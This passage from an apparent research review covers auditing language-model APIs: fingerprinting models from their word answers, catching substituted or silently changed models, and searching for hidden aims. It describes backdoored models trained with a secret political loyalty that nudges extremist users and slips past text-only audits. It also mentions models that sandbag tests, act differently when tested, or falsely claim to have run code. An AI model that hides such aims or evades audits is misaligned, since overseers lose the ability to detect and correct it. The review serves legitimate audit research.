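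Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked 94 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts, nearly all of the form "Name a smell" or "Name a poet". Each model answered every question up to eight times, and the counts of its answers became its profile. To identify an unknown model, Parikh compared its answers with every profile:

$$\text{score}(m) = \sum_{\text{answers}} \log\frac{n_m + 0.1}{N_m + 0.1\,V}$$

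For each answer, n_m is the number of times it appears in model m's profile, N_m is the number of answers to that question in the profile, and V is one more than the number of different answers from all the models combined. Suppose N_m is 8 and V is 20. If "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, appears five times in one model's profile and never in another's, the fraction is 0.51 for the first and 0.01 for the second. A single reply of "petrichor" then makes the first model 51 times as likely as the second.

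From forty answers, the method identified the right model 92.5% of the time. A simpler method that only counted matches with each model's favourite answer was right 76% of the time, so the less common associations also help identify a model. But recognising a model doesn't show how its concepts are arranged, which is also a limit of Schiekiera and colleagues' classifier.

Parikh then checked 96 services that offer open models under their own names, with 384 questions each. The whole audit cost $7.20. Four services didn't match the model they advertised:

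- **Llama 4 Maverick:** This service was really running Gemma 4. It gave that name when asked, and it charged for exactly the number of tokens that Gemma 4 would have used.
- **Kimi K2.5:** The answers matched what the right model gives with its reasoning switched off.
- **Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash:** Parikh could not establish what these services were running.

One of the four alarms was a confirmed substitution, and at least one probably came from a different setting. Hidden instructions from the provider can also cause false alarms. A short system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's message, lowered identification accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

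An auditor of a closed model can compare its new answers with its old ones. This works only if the answers stay stable when the model hasn't changed. Across 14 models, the top answer was the same on 89% of questions weeks to three months later.

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, estimated the error rate of such checks with questions about random numbers, colours, animals and similar things in four languages. When the threshold is set so that false alarms and missed substitutions are equally common, the rate of each is 10.6% for checks that use about 120 answers and 7.3% for the full set of 40 questions. Even at 7.3%, daily checks of an unchanged model would cause about 27 false alarms a year, so an auditor would want a stricter threshold or a second test before raising an alarm. Bruckner excluded models that always reason before answering, which now include some of the most important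 closed models.

These methods work best when one model replaces another. To catch smaller changes, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, looked for prompts on which a model is torn between two tokens. At a temperature T, a gap of Δ between the scores of the two tokens makes one more likely than the other by a factor of

$$e^{\Delta/T}$$

If two tokens have equal scores, the model gives each one half the time. If retraining then raises one score by 0.01, that token becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other at a temperature of 0.001, so the other almost never appears in the answers.

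Each check needs 15 very short replies, three for each of five prompts. Even without a change, three replies to a prompt with two equally likely answers will all match a quarter of the time. Chauvin and colleagues therefore averaged over the prompts and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. They found eight changes on 53 services in 23 days, and a company's public log confirmed one of them. The other seven could be real changes or false alarms. Checking every hour would cost about $0.52 per service per year.

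The method requires a temperature at or near zero, which some leading closed models no longer allow. Token probabilities would make the task easier. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used them to detect a single step of further training, but only 23% of the reachable services on a large marketplace returned them.

Other tests compare a service with a trusted copy of the model, so outsiders can't use them on a closed model. *API-TAIL* (2026) kept false alarms to at most 6.9% on 26 honest services, using 200 requests per check. Results like this depend on the test allowing for harmless differences between services. Parikh cites a study in which the test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) wrongly rejected honest models 53% of the time when the provider had added a prompt.

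### Looking for hidden aims

Text-only methods have the weakest record at finding hidden aims, because the auditor usually doesn't know what to ask about. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 to favour a particular politician. In about 70% of conversations where a user held extreme views that would help the politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them. They otherwise behaved normally.

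The researchers audited each model with five text-only techniques, collecting 30 replies per technique. When the auditor didn't know the politician's name, the techniques never revealed the loyalty, even if the auditor knew what kind of user would trigger it. When the auditor knew the name, the most successful technique revealed the loyalty in 7 to 17% of replies, depending on the model.

An association map of everyday nouns would probably have missed it too. The trained models' word probabilities on ordinary conversations were almost identical to the original models', so their answers to cues such as "dog" or "bridge" would hardly have changed. An auditor would have to include the politician's name among the cues, and even then the loyalty might appear only with the right kind of user.

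False alarms were also common when the auditor knew what to look for. In longer automated audits with full knowledge of the secret, the smallest trained model appeared loyal in 40% of 20 audits, while the same model without the training appeared loyal in 70%. Comparing several candidates helps. When the researchers tried other politicians' names on the medium-sized model, it appeared loyal to the right politician in 18% of replies and to the others in 4 to 8%. An auditor could use the same control in a word task by comparing a suspect name's associations with those of similar names.

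Asking a model about its aims can also cause false alarms. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions to an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B with no planted aim. Four of the model's answers were false confessions, including one that it had a hidden objective.

AuditBench can't be used to calculate its auditor's false-alarm rate, because every model in it had a planted behaviour. The auditor made ten guesses and needed only one to be right, so even a successful run could include nine wrong guesses. Someone auditing a real model would have to investigate all ten.

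A full association map would produce far more false leads. If only one in 10,000 of Schiekiera and colleagues' 12.5 million noun pairs looked odd by chance, the auditor would have 1,250 of them. A forced-choice test of 20 suspect words would take 6,260 questions instead of over 1.5 million and leave many fewer pairs to check, but the auditor would first need reasons to suspect those words. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so an audit that finds no secret is only weak evidence that the model has none.

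### How much access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than a model's answers. With white-box access, auditors can attack a model more effectively, study how it works and train it further to see what emerges. The paper also calls for information about how the company trained and tested the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) cites this work for the point that black-box methods have been unreliable at detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off.

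The strongest counterevidence comes from the experiments with planted secrets. In both AuditBench and the second study by Cywiński and colleagues, the best techniques used only text, although the auditors also had white-box tools. Access to hidden states therefore does not guarantee a better audit, at least with current tools.

This evidence doesn't show that ordinary customers have enough access to find a model's secrets. Some of the successful techniques let the auditor write part of the model's reply or have the model write the user's next message. Companies don't have to offer these options. The planted secrets may also be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Lamerton and Roger's text-only audits failed completely without the politician's name.

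Lamerton and Roger did find the training data useful. A language model given samples of it could pick out conversations that taught the loyalty, even when these made up only about 3% of the data. It became less precise as they became rarer. This supports the part of Casper and colleagues' argument that concerns information about training. For checking bias and noticing changes, though, text answers are often enough to raise a justified suspicion.

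According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), outside auditors' access to anything beyond text answers is "currently highly limited" and depends on what each developer allows. Exceptions include tests that US and British government institutes have run on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and pilot projects with the non-profits METR and Apollo Research.

There are also options between text and full access, often called grey-box access. Besides providing token probabilities or hidden states, a company could let auditors train a copy of the model without seeing its weights. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested a way to use such training in an audit. They trained models on examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small, random part of the adjustable weights to change. If a model already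 has the behaviour in some hidden form, this limited training should be enough to bring it out. They measured the result as

$$R = \frac{\text{strength of the behaviour after limited training}}{\text{strength of the behaviour after full training}}$$

One version of Qwen sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, but the researchers' own test prompts didn't elicit this behaviour. When they let 5% of the adjustable weights change, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. R was 0 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that earlier searches had not found in the model. The method also told seven AuditBench models apart from their original model, using examples that were only related to the hidden behaviour.

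The researchers picked those seven because their behaviours were clear, and they haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. The auditor also has to suspect a particular behaviour before using the method, because it requires written examples of that behaviour. Odd associations in a model's answers could raise such a suspicion, and the training would then check it without relying on how the model plays a word game.
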